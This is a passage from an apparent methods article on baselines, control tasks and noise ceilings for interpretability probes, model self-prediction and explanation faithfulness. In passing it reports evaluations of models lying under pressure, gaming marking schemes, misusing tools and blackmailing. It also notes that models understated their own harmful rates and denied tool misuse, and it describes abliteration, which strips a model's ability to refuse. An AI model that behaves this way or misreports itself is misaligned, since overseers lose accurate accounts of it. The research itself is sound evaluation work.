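Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes have similar accuracy on the real task, but the large one also gets 93% on labels that have no linguistic meaning. Its high accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because the probe could have memorised most of the part-of-speech labels word by word.

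Selectivity also reversed the ranking of two ELMo layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may only mean that a probe can identify the current word more easily from that layer.

In the running example, a probe might train on some rewordings of each situation and then classify others. A control task would randomly label each situation "acts" or "asks" and give all its rewordings the same label. If the probe scores 85% on the control labels, it can recognise the situations, so a score of 88% on the real labels would provide little evidence about the model's choice.

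*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that such a control is too artificial. Some real words, such as "love", can be more than one part of speech, but the control task gives each word a single label. Pure memorisation is therefore the best strategy for the control task but not for the real one, so a probe's score on the control may be a poor guide to how it solved the real task.

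*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, making it the least selective probe compared. Other tests in the same study suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that control tasks assume only the probe can learn the random labels, which may not hold. Selectivity is best read as a warning about memorisation, and no fixed value counts as a pass.

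Recent studies adapt the control to the specific shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe uses an internal state from one point in a model's written reasoning to predict whether transplanting that state into another run will produce the right answer. Early states do so more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting where in the reasoning a state came from.

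The study uses two controls. The first gives all states from the same position one random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. The second shuffles the real labels among states from the same position, much like the shuffle within each type of request. The study scores each probe by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so they detect more than position.

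### A model that never showed the behaviour

A probe may also succeed because the prompt alone predicts the behaviour. For example, Llama-3.3-70B might ask a clarifying question mainly when a request is vague, and any competent model's activations will reflect that vagueness. Shuffling the labels can't detect this, because vagueness is related to the outcome.

Jalal-Kamali tested for it with a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, that had not produced any of the responses. He gave it the same 100 prompts and trained the same kind of probe on its activations to predict what the 70B model would do.

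| Source of the activations | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| 70B model, layer 0 | 0.63 |
| 70B model, layer 20 | 0.74 |
| 70B model, layers 36 to 76 | 0.83 to 0.87 |
| 1B model, deepest layer tested | 0.72 |

Probes on both models would have passed a 70% accuracy threshold. The probe on the 1B model uses information that helps predict the behaviour, but that information can't be the 70B model's decision. About 22 of the 37 points by which the best 70B probe beat chance could therefore be obtained from a model that played no part in the behaviour.

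The remaining gap is harder to interpret because, as Jalal-Kamali concedes, the larger model may represent the prompts in more detail. Another 70B model that rarely asks clarifying questions would have been a better control, because it could represent the prompts equally well. The sample is also small, so the gap is only about two to two and a half standard errors if the two probes' errors are unrelated. In addition, the 70B figure is the best result from several layers.

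His stronger evidence comes from changing the model's activations. He calculated the average difference between the activations before clarifying questions and those before other responses. Adding or subtracting this difference varied the rate of clarifying questions on 50 test prompts between 0% and 86%. Removing it cut the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. These experiments show that the probed information can affect the behaviour, which an accuracy score cannot show.

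### Untrained networks

A network with random weights can serve as a further control. It has learned nothing, but the words of the prompt still affect its activations. If a method scores as well on this network as on a trained one, its score is not evidence of anything the trained network learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this control to sparse autoencoders. These are networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a concept. To check, they have a language model describe when a feature is active. A language model then uses the description to judge whether marked words in new text activate the feature. The more accurate its judgements, the higher the explanation score.

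Heap and colleagues compared trained Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with versions whose weights they had randomised. The explanation scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in small models. In another control, they replaced each word's input with new random numbers every time the word appeared, and scores fell almost to chance. The method therefore needs some regularity in the input, but that regularity doesn't have to come from training.

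Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular words, whereas features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average explanation score can't show that autoencoders learn anything from trained models, but they say explicitly that their result doesn't mean autoencoders learn nothing from them.

One reply in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* suggested that the scores were similar because "active on this word" is the easiest kind of description to write and check, so a network full of single-word features will score well. The reply also quotes a 2023 experiment on a one-layer model with random weights, which found many single-word features but little sense in the others. If the reply is right, the control revealed a flaw in the score more than in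 the autoencoders.

Later comparisons mostly support that reading. In *SAEBench* (2025), features from a trained Pythia model identified known concepts much better than features from a random one, but their explanation scores were only slightly higher. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high explanation scores in a randomly initialised GPT-2. The random model's features did not reappear when the autoencoder was retrained from a different starting point, so reproducibility distinguished the trained model from the random one, although explanation scores did not.

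In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They froze some of its parts at or near random values and trained the rest on real activations. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for explanations and 0.69 for detecting known concepts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones.

They also ran a positive control, using artificial data built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reproduced 71% of the variation in the data. This result is more worrying than the original finding because it concerns what autoencoders recover as well as how researchers score them.

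Comparison with an untrained model can also support a method. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for individual dimensions of a model's activations that correspond to a meaning. Across three models, the average score was 0.76 to 0.84 with trained weights and 0.60 to 0.68 with random ones. The study counted a feature as found if it scored 0.75 or above. With random weights, two of the models had none of the 175 features, and the third had 11. The measured null supports the threshold, although one trained model's average was only about 0.01 above it.

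Shuffling explanations can directly test whether they contain information. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines stored test items for GPT-2 features and finds that a rule that ignores the explanation and checks only whether the middle word is marked beats the language models used as scorers. On ordinary text without this cue, real explanations scored 0.331 and shuffled ones 0.013, so the explanations did contain information, but the stored items were a poor way to measure it.

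### From a range of null results to a margin

Null results can also help researchers decide how far above the null a score has to be before it counts as a success.

In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) tested whether the activations of 25 language models distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They trained each probe 100 times on different samples of sentences, and trained null probes the same way but with shuffled labels. A probe counted as successful if its accuracy was significantly higher than that of the null probes and, on average, at least 5 percentage points higher.

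Li and Kim based the 5-point limit on a separate control. They ran probes on the last word before the two sentences in a pair differ in grammaticality, such as "dogs" in "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". The results ranged from 2.62 points below the null to 1.65 points above it, and they chose 5 as a cautious limit.

The margin matters more than the significance test here, because the 100 training runs draw on the same sentences, and with enough runs even a half-point difference would become significant. Li and Kim set the margin after seeing the control results, which is less convincing than fixing a rule beforehand. But they based it on cases with no signal, so they weren't adjusting it to make the main results pass.

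Researchers can estimate the false pass rate of a margin based on null results. If a study has 40 comparable null results, the next one has a 1 in 41 chance of being the highest so far. Setting the margin just above the highest of the 40 therefore gives a false pass rate of about 2.4%. Raising the margin from 1.65 to 5 points makes false passes rarer, but the control results don't show by how much.

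Other studies can't simply borrow the 5 points either. Adding them to the 0.72 from Jalal-Kamali's small model would give a pass mark of 0.77, which the 70B probe easily exceeds. But with only 100 prompts, 5 points is less than one standard error of the difference between the two probes. Two equally good probes would differ by at least that much in more than a third of such studies.

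## Comparing self-knowledge and explanations with an outside predictor

Jalal-Kamali's small model was an outside predictor that read the same prompts as the large model but had never shown the behaviour. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a similar control for people in 1977. In one experiment, people memorised pairs of words and later named a brand of detergent. Those who had memorised "ocean" and "moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide. When asked why, people seldom mentioned the words and instead said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

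Nisbett and Wilson also asked people who had not taken part to guess which word pairs would affect which answers. These observers' guesses agreed closely with the participants' beliefs about what had influenced them, but neither matched the real effects. The participants knew no more about the causes of their answers than the observers did, and both groups had probably relied on the same common-sense theories.

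The same control works when both predictors do well. If a model correctly predicts 35 of its own choices in 50 scenarios (70%) and an outsider predicts the model's choices equally well, the model's score is no evidence of self-knowledge because, as with the researcher and the uninformed observer, general knowledge of AI assistants was enough to reach it.

A tie doesn't prove that the model lacks self-knowledge, though. Suppose the two predictors agree on 30 scenarios and are right in 25 of them, and each is right in 10 of the 20 where they disagree. Both score 35 out of 50. But the outsider is right 83% of the time when the model agrees and 50% when it doesn't, so the model's predictions contain information that the outsider lacks. That information need not be self-knowledge, since a second outsider might also supply it.

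### An outsider trained on the model's behaviour

An outside predictor may be less accurate than the model itself only because it has no examples of the model's behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) removed that disadvantage in *Looking Inward*. They asked models to predict features of their replies to prompts they had not yet answered, such as the second character, whether a number would be even, or whether they would choose the option that makes more money. They trained each model on examples of its own behaviour, then trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. Both models then predicted the first model's behaviour on kinds of task that had not appeared in the training.

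| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o did not predict Llama better than Llama predicted itself, although GPT-4o was the more capable model, so general ability did not decide the result. The weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.

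Binder and colleagues also used a baseline that always guesses the model's most common behaviour for that type of question. Before training, GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, only slightly more often than this baseline, and no other model beat the baseline.

A 70% pass mark would have led to the wrong conclusion in these experiments. Neither model came close to 70% when predicting itself, yet each was 13 to 17 points more accurate than the outside model predicting it. In another test, Llama predicted whether it would change an answer when a user questioned it. It scored 74.5%, well above the 50% from always naming the most common behaviour. But GPT-4o scored 76.5% after training on Llama's behaviour, so Llama's passing score was not evidence of private knowledge.

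The models also did no better than always guessing the most common behaviour when a question concerned a property of a long reply, such as the sentiment of a film review or the name of a story's main character. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally working out the start of its reply, which would be enough for a one-word answer but not for a story.

Their other main experiment tested whether GPT-4o had only memorised facts about itself. They changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. If it had only memorised facts, its predictions would have matched its old behaviour more often than its new behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

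### An outsider that is almost the same model

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object that GPT-4o and Llama differ in design and training data, so each may be bad at learning to predict the other's behaviour for reasons unrelated to introspection. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped rising after 10,000 examples, at about 35%. A shortage of examples is therefore an unlikely explanation for the low accuracy, but the differences in design and training data could still explain it.

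Song and colleagues compared 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random seed used for training. They measured each model's preference between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence using the probability it assigned to each sentence and its answer to a question such as which sentence is better English. They calculated how well each model's answers predicted its own probabilities and those of every other model.

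Song and colleagues found that models predicted the probabilities of similar models about as well as their own. A model with private access to its own knowledge should predict itself better than it predicts a near-identical model. Even when models predicted their own probabilities, the correlation between predicted and actual values never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, also found no advantage for self-prediction.

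An outside predictor's expected accuracy depends on how closely it resembles the model it is predicting. If another version of the model would be right 70% of the time, the null accuracy is 70%, even if an unrelated model would be right only 50% of the time.

However, a near-identical outsider can make the test too strict. If two models always behave alike, one that knows itself will predict the other just as well, so the comparison will not reveal its self-knowledge. Song and colleagues partly avoided this problem by including models with a wide range of similarity. They found that models predicted themselves no better than the general effect of similarity would suggest. But they tested models without training in self-prediction, whereas Binder and colleagues found clear signs of introspection only after such training.

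In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on a broader task. Each model learned from nearly 24,000 examples to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change its own behaviour. In both cases, the other model predicted that behaviour just as well after training on the same examples. Karvonen and colleagues note that another team found a self-prediction advantage in the same two models on a narrower task, where the edit removed a hint about the answer. They suggest that private knowledge may show on a broad task only after more training. So far, the evidence for such knowledge comes from narrow tasks with short answers.

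### Asking about AI in general

Training an outside predictor for every model takes a lot of resources. As a control, Blandfort and Pawar instead ask a question about AI agents in general, which takes fewer resources because the same model can answer it. They tested six small and medium-sized models and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each larger model with and without reasoning, giving twelve entries in total.

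Seven of the nine evaluations measured knowledge, demographic bias, giving in to a user's pushback, gaming a marking scheme, lying under pressure, misusing tools, and harmful acts such as blackmail. The other two used a simulated airline service desk to measure how often the model broke the airline's rules and how often it transferred the customer to a person. Each evaluation had several conditions, such as different academic subjects, and the task was to predict how often the behaviour occurred in each. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates, which is 1 if the predictions track the rates perfectly and 0 if the predictions are unrelated to the rates or are all the same.

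| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation | Median share of the noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation, model asked about itself | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Description of the situation, model asked about AI in general | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Model's past behaviour, model asked about itself | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Model's past behaviour, read by another model | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Exact test items, model asked about itself | 0.24 | 0.27 |
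| Exact test items, model asked about AI in general | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Exact test items, other models' answers about themselves, averaged | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 | 0.69 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself rather than about AI in general did not. With the exact items, the 95% interval for the difference between the two questions runs from 0.10 in favour of AI in general to 0.03 in favour of the model itself. Blandfort and Pawar had decided beforehand to treat an advantage of less than 0.05 as negligible, a margin based on one fifth of the self-prediction score in their development data. By that standard, the result rules out a meaningful advantage from asking a model about itself.

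The 0.35 for other models' answers makes self-prediction look worse than it is, because it comes from an average of several models, and averaging tends to cancel out individual errors. It is fairer to take one model's answers at a time. These correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models, so a model's answers about itself described other models almost as accurately as they described the model itself.

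Models were also biased when asked about themselves. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw the exact items predicted rates 9 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI in general. The difference was 15 points when models saw only a description of the situation. In the test of tool misuse, many models denied that they would ever misuse tools. Their item-by-item predictions about themselves correlated at 0.06 with their behaviour, compared with 0.43 for their predictions about AI in general. The models evidently had useful information that they did not apply to themselves.

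The larger models showed no clear advantage in predicting their own behaviour from a description of the situation. On four evaluations suitable for all the models, their average advantage was 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which is too wide to rule out a modest improvement. Where the larger models did predict themselves better, they also predicted other models better, which suggests that they have a better general theory of AI assistants.

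### Why the average of other models is not a pass mark

The highest score in the table, 0.53, comes from averaging what other models actually did. It might seem natural to require self-prediction to beat this figure, but Blandfort and Pawar do not, because it mainly measures how alike the models are. They use it to estimate how much of a model's behaviour is specific to that model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r ÷ c)²

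Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the other models' average behaviour, and c is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect predictor could be expected to achieve. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the model-specific share is 56%.

On the knowledge test, the share is only about 4%, since models largely find the same subjects hard. The average of the other models' results correlates at 0.83 with a model's own. A model could know all its own peculiarities and still predict its results less accurately than that average does if it misjudged which subjects are hard for everyone. Models differ widely in breaking the airline's rules, and there the average correlates at −0.09, so a model could predict its own behaviour better than the average does with almost no self-knowledge. The average is also computed from measured behaviour, which a model asked about itself has not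 seen.

Blandfort and Pawar instead tested whether self-prediction adds information beyond the average. Self-predictions made from a description of the situation added nothing detectable. Those made from the exact items had a partial correlation of 0.12 with behaviour (interval 0.05 to 0.20) after controlling for the average. That extra information might come from reading the items carefully rather than from self-knowledge, as in the example of the two predictors who both score 35.

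The airline test results are the most compatible with self-knowledge. Correlations were higher for the model's answers about itself than for its answers about AI in general (0.11 against −0.09 for breaking the rules, and 0.22 against 0.02 for passing the customer to a person). But other models' answers about themselves had correlations of 0.24 and 0.21 for the same two behaviours, and each correlation is based on only seven conditions. The results are too uncertain to establish or rule out self-knowledge.

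### What an explanation adds

In tests of explanations, the outside predictor is one that has not seen the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions. A typical question describes a patient and asks whether the patient has heart disease. A model answers and explains its answer, and five other models then predict what it will say about a similar patient, with and without reading the explanation. In most pairs, the two questions differ in at most two features, such as age or cholesterol.

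The study's main measure is Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

For GPT-5.2, the readers were right 72.5% of the time without the explanation and 82.05% with it. The gain is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, so the NSG is 34.7%. In 1,000 predictions, the explanations would reduce errors from 275 to about 180. An NSG of 100% would mean no errors, and a negative value would mean that the explanations made predictions worse.

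Across the 18 models, the NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, which is good evidence that the explanations helped. Accuracy alone would have shown little, because readers scored above 70% without an explanation for 13 of the models. A researcher who tested only readers with explanations, and set the pass mark at 70%, would have judged the explanations successful for all 13 even if they had contained no information.

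Dividing the gain in accuracy by the possible improvement makes results with different baselines easier to compare, but the score still depends on which model reads the explanations. Explanations raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 34%, and that of gemini-3-flash from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 23%. Gemini-3-flash was more accurate without the explanations than Qwen3-32B was with them.

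Part of the gain also came from correcting readers' tendency to expect a model's answer to change. When a model gave the same answer to both questions, readers without the explanation wrongly expected a different answer 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the reader. With the explanation, this fell to between 12% and 20%. An explanation could have this effect just by making the original answer seem firmer, so a rule that always predicts no change would be a useful extra baseline.

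The NSG varied widely between subjects. It was 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions significantly worse. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also describes 5% to 15% of explanations as highly misleading because all five readers made wrong predictions after reading them. This figure needs a baseline too, since it includes cases where the readers would have been wrong without the explanations.

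### Explanations written by another model

An explanation could help a predictor because it contains useful information about the question, even if it doesn't show how the model reached its answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests for this by replacing each explanation with one from a model that gave the same answer but belongs to a different family.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
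|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The model's own explanation was better than another model's in every family, and none of the 95% intervals for the difference included zero. But the other model's explanation provided about nine tenths of the benefit. For a reader who starts at 72% accuracy, an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG amounts to about one extra correct prediction in every 100. The study presents this advantage as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. If it is, self-knowledge accounts for a small part of the explanations' usefulness.

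Song and colleagues' objection to earlier work also applies here. All the substitute explanations came from models in other families, which may weigh a patient's features differently. If an explanation from a closely related model worked equally well, the remaining advantage would reflect similarity rather than private access.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* ran a comparable test with questions about Wikipedia passages. When readers saw the step-by-step reasoning that Llama-3-8B wrote before its answer, they exactly predicted Llama's next answer in 24 more cases out of 100. When they used the same reasoning to predict other models' answers, the average gain was 18 cases out of 100. About three quarters of the benefit was therefore not specific to Llama, and may have come from what the reasoning revealed about the passage.

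That study also found that short explanations written after the answer added only 3 to 4 correct predictions per 100, far fewer than step-by-step reasoning did. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations written for users were more helpful than the Qwen models' reasoning. The best format evidently depends on the task, so a gain measured with one format should not be the standard for another.

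### When explanations do not help

Karvonen and colleagues reported a less favourable result in August 2026. They collected examples of unexpected behaviour from models' replies to real users and had an AI agent investigate each case by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min", in 26 of 30 replies. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

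Karvonen and colleagues turned the edits into a prediction test. A reader saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and judged whether the edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the correct answers clear, the test included only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. The edits with little effect were also plausible, because the agent had selected them as worth trying.

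Their main result concerns interpretability tools, which translate a model's activations into words or lists of features. The reader, Claude Opus 4.8, ranked a true claim above a false one 81.4% of the time using only the conversation, and between 80.8% and 81.2% of the time with each of three tools. The tools did not help GPT-5.5 either, and two of them made Gemini 3.1 Pro considerably worse.

The results for true and false claims imply that Opus 4.8 was right about 73.5% of the time with no tool and 71.5% of the time with the natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences. Someone who tested only the model with the autoencoder against a fixed 70% pass mark would have declared the tool a success, even though accuracy was about two points higher without it.

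Karvonen and colleagues also gave readers the models' own explanations, the same kind of evidence as in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. The explanations helped none of the five readers, which ranged from the fairly small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

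The choice of model probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since both studies tested Qwen3-8B. Its explanations removed 29% of readers' errors in the questions about patients and similar cases, but none in the test with edited prompts. The comparison isn't exact, because Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering in the first study but not in the second.

This could be partly because stronger readers have less to gain from explanations, and Opus 4.8 is stronger than any reader in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. But the explanations of untrained models did not help the weaker readers either.

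Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because the tasks differ, which seems the best explanation. A patient's record contains a short list of features, so a reader who learns from an explanation which ones are important has most of what they need to predict the model's behaviour on the next patient. In a real conversation, a behaviour can have many possible causes. The study also selected behaviour that had surprised a capable model, so a common-sense explanation was more likely to be wrong. The two results are compatible if explanations help predict routine decisions based on a few known factors but fail on unexpected behaviour. That would limit their value for safety, where unexpected behaviour is often the main concern.

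### The best score a predictor could reach

A predictor's score can be compared with outsiders' accuracy as a lower reference point and a noise ceiling as an upper one. Joon Sung Park and colleagues used both in 2024 when they simulated 1,052 Americans. They gave a language model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each person and had it answer survey questions as that person would. The simulations matched about 69% of people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US questionnaire. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only 81% of their own earlier answers, which sets the noise ceiling. Dividing 69 by 81 gives a normalised accuracy of 0.85.

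This figure makes the simulations look more impressive than 69% does, but it still needs a baseline. Simulations based only on demographic facts and political views had a normalised accuracy of about 0.71. A measure that uses both reference points is

share of the possible gain = (score − baseline) ÷ (ceiling − baseline)

The simulations based on interviews scored 0.85, and the simpler simulations scored 0.71. With a maximum score of 1, the interviews provided 0.14 of a possible gain of 0.29, or 48%.

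People's agreement with their own earlier answers can also be lower than the ceiling, the highest accuracy a predictor could reach. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time. Two of their answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a predictor who always says "yes" will be right 90% of the time. If every survey question had two options and answers varied in this way, a retest agreement of 81% would imply a ceiling of almost 90%, and the simulations would have reached 77% of it rather than 85%. If most answers never changed and the rest were coin tosses, the ceiling would be 81%, as Park and colleagues assumed.

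Researchers can measure the ceiling more directly for a language model, because they can run it many times on the same question. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* does this for two models and calculates the score of a perfect predictor, which always names the model's most common answer. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor's NSG would be 77.8%. The explanations had an NSG of 35.6%, which is 46% of that ceiling. For gemma-3-27B, the explanations had almost the same NSG, 34.9%, but the ceiling was 91.0%, so their score was only 38% of the ceiling.

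A correlation also has a noise ceiling. Suppose a researcher runs a model 20 times in each of many situations to measure how often it asks a question first. The true rates average 40% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so their variance is 0.0225. Sampling error from 20 runs adds about 0.0109. The reliability of the measured rates is the true variance divided by the total, or 0.67. A predictor who knew every true rate would correlate with the measured rates at 0.82, the square root of the reliability. A correlation of 0.24 would then be 29% of the ceiling.

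Blandfort and Pawar estimated ceilings in a similar way, by simulation, and excluded any case with a reliability below 0.5. In the example above, reliability would be that low with nine or fewer runs per situation. They excluded 15 of their 108 combinations of model and evaluation. In nine of these, the behaviour never occurred, and eight of the nine involved the larger models. Excluding these nine was reasonable because there was no variation to predict, but it also removed cases where a model could truthfully have said that it would never do something.

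Karvonen and colleagues could not calculate the best possible score for their readers, because the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them. Their null result is therefore harder to interpret than one where the gap between the baseline and the best possible score is known.

Later studies of digital twins, which are simulations of particular people, were less encouraging than Park's. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared people with their twins in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes and found an average correlation of only about 0.2. Detailed personal data made the twins better at predicting how people differ from one another, but did little to improve predictions of each person's exact answers.

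The two sets of results use different measures, as well as different questions and methods. A twin that always gives the most common answer to each question can be highly accurate without its answers correlating with individual differences. Dividing accuracy by people's own consistency doesn't correct for this, so researchers also have to compare a simulation's accuracy with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

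## Thresholds fixed in advance and later tested against a measured null

Baselines and noise ceilings take time to measure, and many researchers fix a threshold before they have either. They have good reason to, because anyone who sets a threshold after seeing the scores can nearly always find one that their own result passes. But a threshold chosen without a measured null reflects any mistaken assumptions the researcher made about the null, and preregistering it preserves the error.

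### Why fix a threshold early

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical thresholds that an explanation of a small network had to meet. The network reads strings of brackets and, at each position, gives the type of bracket, the depth of nesting and whether the string is still valid. The threshold for behaviour required the network's outputs to be within 0.0001 of an exact algorithm's, on average, on a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. The distance was 0.000174, and McCann reported that the network had missed the threshold.

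If the threshold had not been fixed in advance, McCann could have moved it to 0.0002 or left out the nesting depth, which caused most of the gap. The other two outputs average 0.00008 and would have passed. McCann argues for setting thresholds early because a claim that misses one has failed in a specific way, and no one can quietly replace it with a weaker claim.

McCann calls the result a "near-miss", a category that the thresholds did not include. The label is reasonable only because a decoy network with a deliberately damaged depth output was off by 0.226, about a thousand times as much as the real network. Without that comparison, a reader couldn't tell whether 1.74 times the threshold is close.

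A threshold fixed in advance works well when the researcher already knows the null. Sion required models to reach 70% accuracy on puzzles with two possible answers, where guessing is right half the time, before studying their activations. The first check used 16 puzzles, so a model needed at least 12 correct answers to pass. A guesser would pass with probability 0.04, and a model with a true accuracy of 80% would pass with probability about 0.8. The first model, Qwen3-4B, solved nine, so Sion looked for another.

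### What a fixed number preserves

McCann's network passed the other three thresholds, but it could not have failed them. One required the weights in McCann's description of the network to match the real weights closely. The mismatch was zero because McCann had built the description from those same weights. The other two required the predicted effects of disabling each component to correlate above 0.99 with the measured effects. The correlations were 0.9996 and 0.9997, but the method of prediction is mathematically equivalent to the measurement, apart from a small numerical error. A worthless explanation would have scored just as well, so the false pass rate was close to 100%, and choosing 0.99 in advance did not reduce it.

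McCann originally planned to use a different method of prediction, which gave correlations from −0.63 to 0.59 for five networks, so all five fell short of the 0.99 threshold. The replacement is more accurate, but it made the test impossible for the explanation to fail, even though the threshold stayed the same. A registration therefore has to fix the measurement as well as the threshold. McCann discloses all this and treats the three passes only as checks on the software. When predictions from one network were tested on others trained separately, where they could be wrong, the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69.

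A preset cutoff can also leave a test with nothing to measure. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) studied abliteration, a modification that removes a model's ability to refuse requests. Original and modified versions of two models made 21,600 predictions about whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall, each with a stated confidence. Fafuła had registered the hypothesis that the original versions would more often report a confidence of 0.45 or less.

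No version did so in more than 0.2% of its decisions. This is unsurprising in hindsight, since a model that is less than 50% confident in "up" should choose "down". The share was zero in both versions of one model, Gemma. For the other, Qwen, the difference between versions was statistically significant and in the predicted direction, but it was only 0.15 percentage points, and Fafuła counted the hypothesis as unconfirmed.

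He then tried a cutoff of 0.60, chosen after seeing the data, and labelled the analysis exploratory. At that cutoff, Gemma's share of low-confidence decisions rose from 16% to 30% after the modification, the opposite of what he had predicted. He could have found the problem with 0.45 by first running a few hundred trial decisions on the original models. Those trials would not have shown how the versions differed, so he could have corrected the cutoff without compromising the test.

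### When two right answers are not independent

Sion found a mistaken null before it could affect a result. The study gives Google's Gemma-4-31B puzzles in which two opening moves lead to different rewards by separate paths. The model picks a move, and the study tests whether a probe on the model's activations just before the answer can identify part of the path the model rejects.

Earlier designs let a predictor succeed without that information. In a pilot of 300 puzzles, the target always corresponded to the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a program could find it by picking the smallest number. A later design had one chosen and one rejected state at the relevant step. A control that identified the chosen state and then named the other was right on both puzzles of a pair 81.8% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the probe.

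Sion then wrote new pairs of puzzles in which the rejected path forks into two states, X and Y. In one puzzle X leads to a reward and Y to a dead end, and in the other the outcomes are swapped. The probe has to identify the state that leads to the reward. Under the original plan, a pair counted as a success if the probe was right on both puzzles, and the null was 0.25, the probability that two independent guesses are both right if each has a 50% chance.

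But the twins are almost identical, so a probe's two answers may be linked. Let q be the probability that it names different states in the two puzzles. If it names the same state twice, it is right once and wrong once, and the pair fails. If it names different states, it is either right twice or wrong twice, and without any information these are equally likely. Therefore

P(both right) = q ÷ 2.

| Behaviour of a probe with no information | q | Both right | Accuracy on single puzzles |
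|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the same state | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Answers independently | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Always switches | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A probe could switch its answer between the twins every time by reacting to some irrelevant difference between them. With 200 pairs and a null of 0.25, the 5% pass mark would be 61 pairs with both puzzles right, but a probe that always switches would get about 100. Sion simulated such a probe, and it passed every time.

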